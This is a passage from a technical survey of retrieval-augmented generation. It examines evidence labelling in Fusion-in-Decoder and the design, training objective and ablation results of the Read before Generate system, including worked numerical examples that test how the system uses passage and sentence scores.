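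| Documents in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 32% |
| Random | 34% | 28% |
| Relevant | 74% | 60% |

Both models used relevant documents and largely disregarded random ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the older system behaved differently because its training documents rarely contained relevant information, so it learned to answer without them. Their human annotations fit this account. Given the same documents, WebGPT had 95% of its answer sentences supported, compared with 85% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Alpaca. The models also differ in size and in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training with documents.

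Instructions also affect how much a model relies on its documents. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only from the supplied passages, which were true but off-topic. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% of the answers right when asked to rely on its own knowledge. The test covered only 37 distinct questions, most of them about well-known facts. Documents make the clearest difference when a model cannot answer from memory. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on questions about a fictional world called Aventuria. Both scored close to the minimum without retrieval, and every version with retrieval did far better.

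Small models may still have trouble using their documents. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models questions they could not answer alone, each with a passage chosen because it contained the answer's words. The 7-billion-parameter model got 14.6% right by exact match, or about 21% with more lenient marking. In 61% of its failures on such passages, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. But some passages may not have answered the question, since a passage can contain "1932" without saying anything about the bridge the question asks about. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 75.6% of the questions had a matching passage, so many of the matches were probably accidental.

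### Mining labels for evidence

*Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi, 2021) centers on the difference between containing an answer and supporting it. In the paper's terms, a passage is evidentiality-positive if it gives correct evidence for the output and evidentiality-negative if it does not, even if it contains the answer's words. In a sample of 20 training questions for which a top-ranked passage contained the answer's words, such passages did not support the answer in 30% of cases.

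They had also looked at 50 errors by FiD on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Faulty or ambiguous data explained 23 of them, but in many other cases the retriever had found the right evidence and FiD had relied on another passage. When asked who was the last person executed in the United States, FiD attended most to a passage on Billy Bailey, the last person executed there by hanging.

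The remedy is to teach FiD to recognise evidence during training. This takes labels, which most datasets lack, so Asai and colleagues mine them by leaving out one passage at a time. For short-answer questions they split the top 20 passages into two groups of ten. Within each group, an already trained FiD answers the question ten times, each time with a different passage masked. Let c_i be 1 if the answer is correct with passage i masked, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

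- passage i is positive if c_i = 0 and c_j = 1 for every other passage j;
- passage i is negative if c_i = 1 and c_j = 0 for every other passage j.

A positive passage is one that FiD cannot do without, and a negative passage is one that misleads it. With four passages instead of ten, the outcomes might look like this:

| c_1 | c_2 | c_3 | c_4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Passage 2 is positive |
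| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Passage 3 is negative |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |

The third row arises when two passages both give the answer, so masking either one does no harm, or when FiD can answer from what it learned in training. The fourth arises when FiD needs two passages together. The rule finds no evidence in any of these cases. It also requires a generator that uses its documents at least some of the time. FiD does so on Natural Questions, where 99.5% of its correct answers appear word for word in a passage, but the ELI5 generator that wrote much the same answer when given random paragraphs would probably yield few labels.

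Other tasks need different labeling rules. Fact verification has only two output classes, so a model is often right by chance. A passage is therefore labeled positive only if the model predicts correctly in every run that includes it. For dialogue, a passage is positive if including it raises the reply's average F1 by more than 0.1, and negative if including it lowers F1 by more than 0.1. Because F1 measures word overlap, the labels share its weakness. For example, a passage on electric skateboards received a positive label for a reply about when people invented the skateboard.

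Leave-one-out mining labels only some passages, so Asai and colleagues use its results, along with human-marked evidence from Natural Questions, to train a separate labeller. This RoBERTa classifier takes the question, one passage and the correct answer, and outputs the probability that the passage is evidence. Having the answer makes the task much easier. In the bridge example, the labeller only has to check whether a passage says that the bridge opened in 1932. The labeller then marks every passage in the generator's training data as positive or negative.

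### The joint loss

The new generator has FiD's encoder and two decoders. One decoder attends to all the passages and writes the answer. The other takes a single encoded passage at a time and predicts its label, without access to the correct answer. Training minimises

L = L_gen + λ·L_class

L_gen = −Σ_j log p(y_j | y_1 … y_(j−1), q, P)

L_class = −Σ_i log p(e_i | q, p_i)

where q is the question, P the set of passages, y_j the j-th word piece of the correct answer, and e_i the label of passage p_i. The weight λ is 0.5 for question answering and dialogue and 0.1 for fact verification. At 0.5, a passage whose correct label gets a probability of 0.8 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 adds about 1.15.

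The decoder that writes the answer never receives the predicted labels. They can influence it only through the shared encoder, which has to represent each passage in a way that shows whether it is evidence. The method therefore has no scores for weighting, deleting or marking passages when it answers a question, which avoids the risk that the generator ignores such scores.

### Results and ablations

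Asai and colleagues compared their generator with FiD at the same size on five datasets, using 20 passages per question.

| Dataset | Task | Measure | FiD | With evidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search queries | EM | 48.3 | 49.8 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | EM | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| FaVIQ-Ambig | Fact verification | Accuracy | 64.3 | 65.7 |
| FEVER (development set) | Fact verification | Accuracy | 89.5 | 89.8 |
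| Wizard of Wikipedia (development set) | Dialogue | F1 | 16.9 | 17.9 |

The gains are consistent but small. The ablations, all on development sets, show where they come from.

| Version | Natural Questions | FaVIQ-Ambig | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.9 | 69.6 | 17.9 |
| Labeller trained without leave-one-out data | 47.6 | 69.2 | 17.7 |
| Labels from simple rules | 47.3 | 69.1 | 18.0 |
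| No label prediction | 46.9 | 67.8 | 16.9 |

Learning to predict labels of some kind accounted for most of the improvement on FaVIQ-Ambig and all of it on Wizard of Wikipedia. The simple rules had an advantage on these two datasets because they used annotations that the full method did not, such as the title of the article containing the evidence. On Natural Questions, where the rule only looked for the answer's words, better labels accounted for more than half of the gain. The leave-one-out data added 0.2 to 0.4 points. On FaVIQ-Ambig, this gain was about 17 of 4,260 claims, which could easily be chance.

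Asai and colleagues checked the labels by hand on 50 questions sampled from Natural Questions, with up to two positive and two negative passages each. They agreed with 95% of the positive labels and 96% of the negative ones. The test was demanding because all the negative passages contained the answer's words. But the researchers were judging their own labels, on the one dataset for which the labeller had learned from human annotations. The check is weak evidence about label quality in fact verification or dialogue, where the labeller had only mined examples of the task to learn from.

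None of the main scores measures faithfulness. The closest evidence is a study of 192 FaVIQ-Ambig claims on which the two generators gave different verdicts and attended most to different passages. The new generator's top passage was more relevant in 43% of cases and FiD's in 14%. In the rest, the two passages were equally relevant or equally irrelevant. Training on labels appears to shift attention towards evidence. But attention to a passage doesn't prove that the verdict depends on it, and FiD sometimes reached the right verdict while attending most to an irrelevant passage.

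### What a label for a whole passage misses

A passage usually has several sentences, and a single label covers them all. In the bridge example, document A is labeled positive because it gives the bridge's opening date, 1932, but the label applies equally to the sentence with the design date, 1923. Training a generator on such labels teaches it to consult document A but doesn't help it choose between the years. Sentence scores of 0.70 and 0.15 distinguish the two sentences.

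This limitation matters more for long answers. An ELI5 answer may need one sentence from each of several passages. A sentence-level reader can spread its probability over those sentences, whereas a yes-or-no label marks each passage as either all evidence or none.

Passage labels have one advantage over normalised sentence scores in that they can show when evidence is missing. The generator predicts each label independently, so it can mark every passage negative when the retriever has found nothing useful.

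## 2022: how Read before Generate scores sentences and passes the scores on

Read before Generate (RBG) uses the evidence probability of each sentence to help choose every word in the answer. Su and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab published the design in May 2022. Su's doctoral thesis, finished that August, links the design to QFS-BART's mixed results on the DUC data. Su suspected that the question-answering model gave inaccurate relevance scores on those documents, and that a model trained together with the generator might do better.

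### Retrieving the documents

RBG starts with a dense passage retriever (DPR). Two BERT encoders turn the question and each document into vectors of 768 numbers, and the document's score is their dot product. A document can rank high without sharing any words with the question. The retriever searches the KILT benchmark's August 2019 Wikipedia snapshot, which has 5.9 million articles. Su and colleagues trained it on several KILT tasks at once, including trivia questions, fact verification and dialogue, because long-form questions cover so many topics. They tried passing on 5, 10, 20 and 50 documents and settled on 10.

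The retriever uses its scores only to choose the documents. Neither the reader nor the generator receives the scores, so the best match starts with no advantage over the tenth-best.

### A reader trained on short answers

Long-form datasets don't mark which sentences are evidence, so Su and colleagues needed a reader that already worked reasonably well on unfamiliar questions. They chose SpanBERT (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a variant of BERT with two changes to pre-training that suit the search for answer spans. SpanBERT learns to fill in hidden runs of whole words, 3.8 words long on average, rather than single word pieces hidden at random. It also learns to predict each hidden word from its position and the vectors just outside the two ends of the run, so those vectors come to carry information about the whole phrase. On five question-answering datasets, SpanBERT's F1 averaged 2.9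 points higher than that of a BERT model trained by the same team. Those results are for a large model, while RBG uses the smaller "base" version.

Su and colleagues then trained SpanBERT for four epochs (passes through the data) on six datasets from a 2019 question-answering competition. The organisers had converted the datasets to a single format (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*).

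| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Source of the passages | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowd workers | Wikipedia | 86,588 |
| NewsQA | Crowd workers | News articles | 74,160 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia sites | Web pages | 61,688 |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Web snippets | 117,384 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers | Wikipedia | 72,928 |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | 104,071 |

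The variety should help the reader with new topics, but the data differ from RBG's task in two ways. The answers are short spans, such as names and dates, while many ELI5 questions ask how or why, and every passage contains its answer. Fisch and colleagues left out unanswerable questions because they could not generate them reliably for datasets that had none. They also removed the distractor paragraphs that HotpotQA normally mixes in with the relevant ones. The reader was therefore never trained to recognise that a passage contains no answer, although RBG gives it ten documents per question and some are likely to be useless. One competing team, from Apple, addressed this by adding negative examples and a "no answer" option, but Su and colleagues mention nothing similar.

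### From word probabilities to sentence scores

The reader takes the question together with one document at a time. For document i, it produces a probability that the evidence starts at word w and a probability that it ends there. The score of sentence S within the document is

R_i(S) = ½·Σ_w [P_start(w) + P_end(w)]

where the sum runs over the words of S. Each of the two distributions adds up to one over the document, so the sentence scores also add up to one, thanks to the factor of ½. R_i(S) is the average of two probabilities, that the evidence starts in S and that it ends in S. Su's thesis prints the formula without the ½, in which case the scores in each document add up to two.

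Suppose the reader gives "1932" the highest probability of being the answer in document A, but gives some probability to the whole sentence "The bridge opened in 1932". Its start probabilities might be 0.25 for "The" and 0.45 for "1932", and its end probability 0.78 for "1932". The sentence then scores ½ × (0.25 + 0.45 + 0.78) = 0.74. Dividing the same total probability differently among the words wouldn't change the score, so the score doesn't depend on how much of the sentence the reader predicts as the answer.

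Su and colleagues give two reasons for scoring sentences. First, the retrieved documents may repeat, complement or contradict one another, so the generator needs explicit guidance on which parts matter. Second, a supporting sentence provides the minimum context that an answer span needs, which they consider especially important when a system combines several documents. For example, the answer "1932" means little without mention of the bridge and its opening. Sentences are also easier to match between SpanBERT and BART than word pieces, because the two models split words differently.

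The argument about context holds when the generator receives the sentence as a unit, as it does with deletion or marking. RBG instead turns the sentence scores back into scores for separate words. "Bridge", "opened" and "1932" all gain probability, but the copy distribution doesn't indicate that they belong to the same sentence.

### Comparing sentences across documents

Su and colleagues join the scores from the K documents and apply a function they call "Norm" to get one distribution over all the sentences. They don't define Norm, and the choice of function makes a large difference.

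If Norm divides every score by the total, which is the simplest reading, each of the K documents would get exactly 1/K of the probability, because the scores within each document already add up to one. With ten documents, a useless document would get 10%, the same as one that contains the answer, and no sentence could score above 0.10. Further training couldn't correct this, because it could only move probability between sentences in the same document.

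A softmax would instead flatten the scores. Exponentiating numbers between 0 and 1 gives results between 1 and 2.72, so the best sentence could get at most 2.72 times the probability of the worst. Among 100 sentences, its share would be below 3%. Su's thesis omits the ½, so scores there could reach 2, which would allow a ratio of about 7.4.

For scores to be comparable across documents, the reader would have to apply its softmax to the words of all the documents together. The table shows the bridge example under each of the three readings. The first two rows start from scores of 0.16, 0.74 and 0.10 for the sentences in document A and 1.00 for the only sentence in document B.

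| Normalisation | Bridge designed in 1923 | Bridge opened in 1932 | Crowds | Toll ended in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Softmax over the sentence scores | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Softmax over the words of all documents | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The opening sentence ranks first only in the last row. In the other two, the toll sentence ranks first because it is the only sentence in its document. Real documents usually have several sentences, which makes the effect less extreme, but the reader still cannot mark a whole document as irrelevant.

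The last row shows what an evidence probability should look like, but Su and colleagues describe separate distributions for each document. They also apply a further Norm, which would be unnecessary with a softmax over all the words because the sentence scores would already add up to one. Even with such a softmax, the reader would not have been trained to give low raw scores to a document without an answer.

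There seems to be no released code that would settle the matter. Su and colleagues do not link to any for RBG, and their paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, lists only datasets. The entry for *CAiRE-COVID* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which presented an earlier question-answering system, does link to code.

### The generator and the switch

The generator, FiD-BART, is the large version of BART with the Fusion-in-Decoder arrangement. Su and colleagues chose BART for its strong results in writing long summaries. Each document can have up to 300 word pieces, and so can the answer.

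RBG adds a copy distribution and a switch between copying and generating, in the style of the pointer-generator. At each step, the decoder's last layer produces a vector h_dec. RBG compares h_dec with the encoder's vectors h_enc to get attention weights A, and uses them to calculate the switch:

A = softmax(h_dec·h_encᵀ)

h_c = A·h_enc

p_gen = σ(W_c·h_c + W_g·h_dec)

W_c and W_g are learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As before, a lower p_gen means more copying.

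Unlike the pointer-generator, RBG uses A only for the switch and takes its copy values from the reader. If E(S) is the evidence probability of sentence S after normalisation, the copy value of word w is

C(w) = Σ E(S)

with one term for every place where w occurs in the documents. A word that appears in three sentences collects the scores of all three. With G(w) as the generator's own probability for the word, the final probability is

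P(w) = p_gen·G(w) + (1 − p_gen)·C(w)

The reader's scores enter the calculation only in the last formula. They don't change the cross-attention, so the generator still draws on every document as it would without a reader. They don't affect the switch either, since p_gen depends only on the vectors from BART. So p_gen doesn't directly reflect whether the reader scores one sentence far above the rest or scores them all about the same.

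### The calculation for the bridge

Su and colleagues give no numerical example, so the calculation here applies their formulas to the four bridge sentences, with evidence probabilities of 0.15, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. It treats each word as one unit.

The copy values don't form a probability distribution as printed. Every word receives the full score of its sentence, so a sentence of five words counts five times. The total is

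6 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 5.05

which is the average sentence length, weighted by evidence probability. A working system presumably corrects for this somewhere. Otherwise a common word could get a "probability" above one, and training could lower the loss without limit by exploiting that. The simplest correction is to divide by the total.

| Word | Copy value as printed | Divided by 5.05 |
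|---|---|---|
| the | 1.00 | 0.198 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.178 |
| bridge | 0.85 | 0.168 |
| 1932 | 0.70 | 0.139 |
| 1923 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 1950 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

"The" comes first because it occurs in every sentence. The right year is still more than four times as likely as the design year, which is the kind of guidance the reader should provide.

Now suppose that the generator has written "The bridge opened in" and leans towards the wrong year, with a probability of 0.50 for "1923", 0.40 for "1932" and practically zero for "the". The outcome depends on the switch:

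| p_gen | P(1923) | P(1932) | P(the) | Most likely of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.406 | 0.348 | 0.040 | 1923 |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.269 | 0.099 | 1932 |
| 0.2 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.158 | 1932 |
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.165 | 0.178 | the |

The mixture prefers "1932" to "1923" when

(1 − p_gen) × (0.139 − 0.030) > p_gen × (0.50 − 0.40)

which is true for p_gen below about 0.52. Below about 0.13, the most common word in the documents takes over and the sentence falls apart. The reader's scores can therefore correct the year only if p_gen lies between these two values.

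The upper limit depends on the normalisation. With the values exactly as printed, it would be about 0.85. Sharing each sentence's score equally among its words, which also makes the total one, gives 0.53. Dividing the sentence scores by the number of documents first, as in the simplest reading of Norm, lowers it to about 0.37.

Sentence length matters even more. If every sentence had 25 words, the copy values of the two years would shrink to 0.028 and 0.006, and p_gen would have to be below 0.18 for the right year to be the more probable one. Wikipedia sentences are rarely as short as the ones about the bridge, so the scores probably have less influence on a single disputed word than the example suggests. Repetition increases their influence, because the scores add up when a year appears in several high-scoring sentences.

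### One copy distribution for the whole answer

The reader scores sentences using only the question and the documents, so the copy distribution C(w) stays the same throughout the answer. After "The bridge opened in", a pointer-generator can put most of its copying weight on years. RBG's copy distribution gives "1932" the same probability, 0.139, at that point as it does at the start of the answer and just after the answer has given the year.

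Su's thesis describes this as "dynamic global salient information prediction". The scores are global because they cover all the documents. They adapt to the question and change during training, but stay fixed within an answer. Only the switch and the generator's own probabilities change from word to word. The switch has to rise for function words and the generator's own phrases, and drop for facts. When it drops, every word in the documents gets more probability from copying, in proportion to its copy value, whether or not it fits the sentence.

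This hurts long answers more than short ones. Suppose someone asks when the bridge opened and when the toll ended. The sentence about the opening should guide the first half of the answer, and the sentence about the toll should guide the second. RBG has to split the probability between them for the whole answer, so "1932" and "1950" compete in both halves. The copy distribution also lacks anything like the pointer-generator's coverage mechanism to reduce the weight of facts the answer has already used.

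If both years appear only in one sentence, such as "Engineers finished the design in 1923 and the bridge opened in 1932", they get the same copy value. The difference between their final probabilities is then

P(1923) − P(1932) = p_gen × (0.50 − 0.40)

which is positive for any p_gen above zero. The generator's mistake survives however confident the reader is in the sentence.

The scores can have more effect on an answer's subject. Each word the decoder writes becomes part of its input for the rest of the answer, so when several continuations are plausible, a small change in their probabilities can alter everything that follows. For example, if copying makes "opened" more likely than "toll" early on, the decoder's attention will probably shift to the passage about the opening, and the next words will probably be about the opening too. RBG's scores should therefore improve relevance more than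 faithfulness.

A generator can copy words from its passages at each decoding step without a separate reader to score the evidence. *A Copy-Augmented Generative Model for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds a pointer-generator to FiD and uses the cross-attention of the decoder's last layer as the copy distribution. The change requires 1,537 extra parameters, whereas RBG needs a second language model. With 25 passages per question, exact match rose from 48.5 to 51.4 on Natural Questions and from 67.5 to 68.4 on TriviaQA.

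Liu and colleagues also wanted to improve faithfulness, and expected that a generator more likely to copy words from its input would make up less. In one of their examples, plain FiD says the film *A Hologram for the King* was shot in "Dubai in Germany", while the copying version answers "Hurghada in Egypt", which is in the retrieved passage. They measured exact match, not whether the passages supported the answers, and the answers are only about two words long, so the results may not carry over to paragraphs. Still, the results suggest that part of any benefit from RBG's copy distribution could come from copying itself rather than from the reader's guidance.

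### What joint training rewards

After its training on short answers, the reader trains further along with the generator, "using the golden answer in a distantly supervised way", as Su and colleagues put it. Distant supervision means learning from a substitute for labels, in this case the reference answer. Su and colleagues don't print a loss function, but the usual choice is clear. See and colleagues minimised the negative logarithm of the mixed probability of each reference word, and *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) describes the same kind of loss as standard practice for FiD. For a reference answer with the words y_1, y_2 and so on, the loss is

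L = −Σ_t log P(y_t)

The effect on the reader follows from the formula for P(w). If n_S(y_t) is the number of times that the reference word y_t occurs in sentence S, then raising the sentence's evidence probability E(S) lowers the loss at the rate

g(S) = Σ_t (1 − p_gen,t) × n_S(y_t) / P(y_t)

This leaves out the division by the total copy value, which rescales the rate and penalises long sentences. Because the sentences share a fixed amount of probability, training raises the score of a sentence with an above-average rate and lowers the combined score of the others.

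The only property of a sentence that this formula uses is how often it contains the words of the reference answer. If the reference is "It opened in 1932", then "The bridge opened in 1932" contains three of its four words. "Contrary to legend, no bridge opened in 1932" contains the same three and would get the same reward, even though it contradicts the answer. "The mayor cut the ribbon three years after the crash of 1929" supports the answer but shares no words with it, so it gets no reward. If the reference is wrong about the year, training favours sentences that contain the wrong year. This reward for lexical overlap is much like the ROUGE target that Fan and colleagues used for their extractive model.

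Each shared word has a weight of (1 − p_gen) / P(y), so words to which the model already gives a high probability count for less. Suppose p_gen is 0.5, the generator alone gives "in" a probability of 0.90 and "1932" a probability of 0.40, and mixing in the copy probabilities changes these to 0.54 and 0.27. "1932" then gets twice the weight of "in". Names and numbers that the generator is unlikely to produce on its own get the most weight, and these are often the words that make a sentence evidence. At steps where the model copies very little, 1 − p_gen is close to zero, so the reader learns almost nothing.

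RBG retrieves from Wikipedia, but the reference answers in its training data come from Reddit (ELI5) and from crowd workers' replies to Bing searches (MS MARCO). If people had written these answers from the retrieved documents, shared names and numbers would often point to the sentences they had used. Because they didn't, much of the overlap will reflect only a shared topic. The reader also isn't given the reference answer when it scores a sentence, so it can only learn which kinds of sentences tend to share words with such answers. This is a reasonable way to learn relevance, but it provides no direct signal about whether a sentence supports an answer.

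"Distantly supervised" could also mean that the reader has its own loss, with spans that match the reference answer used as labels. That would be closer to the reader's earlier training, since the competition data for TriviaQA and SearchQA label every occurrence of the answer string as a correct span. A paragraph-long reference answer hardly ever appears word for word in a document, so these labels would need looser matching, and the reader would still be rewarded for overlap.

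The same loss also trains the switch. Raising p_gen lowers the loss whenever the generator gives the reference word a higher probability, G(y), than the copy distribution does, C(y). In the bridge calculation, the generator gives "1932" a probability of 0.40 and the copy distribution gives it 0.139, so training on this example pushes p_gen up, away from the range in which the mixture picks the right year. This can happen because the loss depends on the probability of the reference word, not on whether that word is the most probable one.

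Training also improves the generator, which may learn to prefer "1932" by itself. But if the copy values are properly normalised, the model gains from copying only when the generator gives the right word a very low probability, below about 3% for sentences of 25 words. Copying is therefore best suited to supplying words that the generator would rarely produce, such as some rare names, and least suited to choosing between a right and a wrong detail when both are plausible, such as two years.

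Su and colleagues also use overlap to choose the final model. They train for 50,000 steps, test the model every 500 steps and keep the version with the best ROUGE score on an eighth of the evaluation set.

### Retrieval-augmented recovery

RBG's other new component is a pre-training task, retrieval-augmented recovery (RAR), which addresses the tendency of generators to ignore their documents. BART's original pre-training asks it to repair damaged text with nothing but its own parameters to draw on, which rewards memory. RAR gives the model retrieved documents for a similar repair job. It works in four steps:

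1. Take a sentence from Wikipedia.
2. Use BM25, a standard keyword search method, to retrieve documents that resemble the sentence, and discard the sentence itself from the results.
3. Hide 30% of the words in the sentence, and treat what is left as the question.
4. Train RBG to write out the full sentence from this "question" and the documents.

For example, the task might hide "1932" in the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932". A model that hasn't learned the date can restore it only by finding it in one of the documents.

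Su and colleagues use a million sentences from T-REx, a dataset that links facts in a knowledge base to the Wikipedia sentences that state them. Each sentence expresses at least one fact, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as the bridge, its opening date and 1932. This selection should keep the model from processing sentences with no factual content.

The documents are more useful here than in ordinary training on ELI5. As Su and colleagues describe the procedure, the search uses the original sentence, before any words are hidden, so a document that contains a hidden word such as "1932" ranks higher. This makes the task easier than answering real questions, where the search can't use words from the answer, but it also means that using the documents usually helps. Chen and colleagues attributed the older ELI5 system's failure to use its documents to training in which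 they were rarely relevant, whereas in RAR they usually are.

This task also trains the reader better. The words the generator cannot predict are mostly the hidden ones, which have the largest weights in g(S), and a document sentence that contains them is quite likely to state the missing fact. The reward still depends only on overlap, but overlap is a better sign of evidence here than it is with a Reddit answer. However, the reader has to work from a sentence with gaps, although all its earlier training was on questions.

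Su and colleagues mention no rule for hiding the words that carry the fact. If the choice is random, a one-word fact such as a year stays visible in 70% of cases, and the model can copy it from the damaged sentence without using the documents. Some of the hidden words will be "the" or "in", which any language model can restore. BART may also remember the facts, since they come from Wikipedia. All of this makes the documents less necessary, but a million sentences should still include many in which a hidden name or number can be recovered only from the documents.

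RAR does not require a reader. An ordinary FiD generator could train on the same million sentences and learn to rely more on its documents, so comparing the complete RBG system with plain FiD cannot isolate the effect of the sentence scores.

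## What the Read before Generate ablations show

RBG scored higher than plain FiD on both datasets that Su and colleagues tested, with ROUGE-L rising from 25.70 to 26.46 on ELI5 and from 24.64 to 24.72 on MS MARCO. RBG also ranked first on the KILT leaderboard for ELI5, with a combined score of 2.62, compared with 2.36 for Krishna and colleagues, whose system made little use of the documents it retrieved. A high rank on that leaderboard is weak evidence of good answers. The second-place entry scored 2.46 despite a ROUGE-L of about 16, because its retriever found the annotated documents more often.

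These figures compare whole systems. Su and colleagues ran ablations on MS MARCO to separate the effects of RBG's parts, and asked people to compare answers from different versions.

### Small differences in overlap

The ablations cover 6,980 MS MARCO questions. In the table, "pre-training" means retrieval-augmented recovery, the task of restoring damaged sentences using retrieved documents.

| Version | ROUGE-L | F1 |
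|---|---|---|
| Full RBG | 24.72 | 27.52 |
| Without the reader | 24.66 | 27.30 |
| Without the pre-training | 24.65 | 27.38 |
| Without either | 24.64 | 27.08 |
| With the reader frozen | 24.51 | 25.85 |
| With random documents | 22.84 | 25.23 |

Adding the reader to a pre-trained system raised ROUGE-L by 0.06 and F1 by 0.22. Adding it to a system without the pre-training raised them by 0.01 and 0.30. Su and colleagues give no confidence intervals or results from repeated training runs, so differences this small could be chance. Cutting the number of documents from ten to five changed ROUGE-L by 0.09, more than adding the reader did.

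The choice of scoring software can change a ROUGE score by far more than the 0.06 gap in the ablation table. *Towards Effective Long-Form QA with Evidence Augmentation* (Yu, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the ROUGE package used for KILT treats "User" and "user" as different words, gives no credit for a word with a comma attached, and counts a repeated word only once. Google's package does none of this. The paper's BART model scored 29.9 on ELI5 with Google's package, while Su and colleagues report 22.69 for BART, though the two models may also differ in training. Changing the package would change every row of the ablation table, but not necessarily by the same amount, so the 0.06 gap could easily disappear or reverse.

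The row without either component has the same scores as plain FiD, to the second decimal. Removing the reader therefore seems to remove the copy distribution and the switch as well, which leaves an ordinary FiD generator. If so, the 0.06 difference combines the effect of the reader's guidance with that of copying in general. Liu and colleagues had improved FiD on short answers just by letting it copy, so the ablation can't show that the reader's choice of sentences made any difference.

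The most surprising result is that a frozen reader did worse than no reader, by 0.15 on ROUGE-L and 1.45 on F1. The frozen reader keeps what it learned from the six short-answer datasets while only the generator continues to train. Su and colleagues present the result as proof that joint training works, but it also means that evidence scores from an ordinary question-answering model lowered the answers' scores. Joint training raised F1 by 1.67 over the frozen reader, and 1.45 of that only made up for the loss.

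The frozen reader may have scored the wrong sentences highly, since it had never been trained on passages without an answer. But it may also have identified evidence better than the jointly trained reader and still led to a lower F1. This could happen because joint training rewards the reader for favouring sentences that share words with the reference answer, and F1 measures shared words. The drop in F1 is consistent with either explanation, but it does show that the sentence scores change what the generator writes, which is one of the assumptions behind the design.

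With random documents, RBG's ROUGE-L on MS MARCO fell by 1.88, to below the 23.26 that BART scored without any documents. In Krishna and colleagues' test on ELI5, ROUGE-L fell by only 0.22. RBG clearly uses its documents on MS MARCO, but the reader may not be the reason. Plain FiD scored 1.38 higher than BART on the same questions, so it must also have benefited from the documents, but Su and colleagues did not test FiD with random documents.

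### Larger gains where retrieval is good

Su and colleagues also compared RBG with FiD on subsets of the MS MARCO questions, chosen by the quality of the retrieved documents. They measured quality by the retriever's score for the top document and by the overlap of short word sequences between the documents and the reference answer.

| Questions included | Number | FiD ROUGE-L | RBG ROUGE-L | Difference |
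|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,980 | 24.64 | 24.72 | +0.08 |
| Retrieval score above 75 | 5,811 | 24.70 | 25.46 | +0.76 |
| Retrieval score above 80 | 3,188 | 25.63 | 26.53 | +0.90 |
| Retrieval score above 85 | 1,001 | 26.81 | 27.96 | +1.15 |
| Overlap above 0.4 | 3,493 | 28.04 | 28.59 | +0.55 |
| Overlap above 0.6 | 1,470 | 33.62 | 34.38 | +0.76 |
| Overlap above 0.8 | 489 | 45.25 | 46.29 | +1.04 |

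They conclude that RBG is especially effective with good documents, but the same numbers imply that it does harm with bad ones. RBG gains 0.76 on 5,811 questions but only 0.08 on all 6,980, so it must lose on the other 1,169. If each score is an average over questions, FiD gets about 24.3 on those and RBG about 21.0. When the questions are split by overlap instead, RBG loses only about 0.4 points on the half with the least overlap.

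Such a loss could come from the reader's lack of a "no answer" option. When all ten documents are useless, the copy distribution still pulls the answer towards some of their sentences. The pre-training may also contribute, because it trains the generator to rely on its documents. One chart compares versions with and without the reader, both lacking this pre-training, and the reader's advantage again grows with document quality.

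The overlap rows are partly circular. If the documents contain the reference answer's words, a system that copies more will match more of them, whether or not it copies the right facts. The retrieval score doesn't depend on the reference answer, so the upper rows are better evidence.

On ELI5, document quality hardly affected RBG's score. Its ROUGE-L was 26.35 for all questions in this breakdown and 26.38 for those with a retrieval score above 80, while on MS MARCO the same restriction raised it from 24.72 to 26.53. Su and colleagues did not run the random-document test on ELI5, the dataset on which Krishna and colleagues had found the problem. RBG's larger gain over FiD on ELI5 may therefore have little to do with finding evidence.

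RBG scored lower when it received more documents. Its ROUGE-L was 24.72 with 10 documents, 24.39 with 20 and 23.43 with 50, and the last score is close to BART's with no documents. A reader should be most useful when a generator receives many documents, because there is more irrelevant text to ignore. Without matching figures for plain FiD, we can't tell whether the reader slowed the decline.

Retrieval still limits much stronger generators. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares retrieved passages with full documents as input for five frontier models. On answerable questions about research papers, every model did better with the full documents than with passages from any retrieval method. Scoring sentences can't make up for evidence the retriever left out.

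### The human comparisons

Fifteen researchers and students in computer science judged the answers. For each comparison, Su and colleagues took 50 MS MARCO questions and had three annotators rate each answer's fluency, relevance and factual correctness from 1 to 3, which gave 150 judgments per quality. Annotators' ratings had to be consistent with which of the two answers they thought was better. The two answers appeared in random order.

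| Comparison | Quality | Prefer with | Prefer without | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Relevance | 57% | 17% | 26% | 0.12 |
| Reader | Correctness | 45% | 25% | 30% | 0.06 |
| Reader | Fluency | 35% | 15% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Pre-training | Relevance | 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.16 |
| Pre-training | Correctness | 47% | 23% | 30% | 0.08 |
| Pre-training | Fluency | 43% | 40% | 17% | 0.62 |
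| Full RBG against FiD | Relevance | 48% | 18% | 34% | 0.33 |
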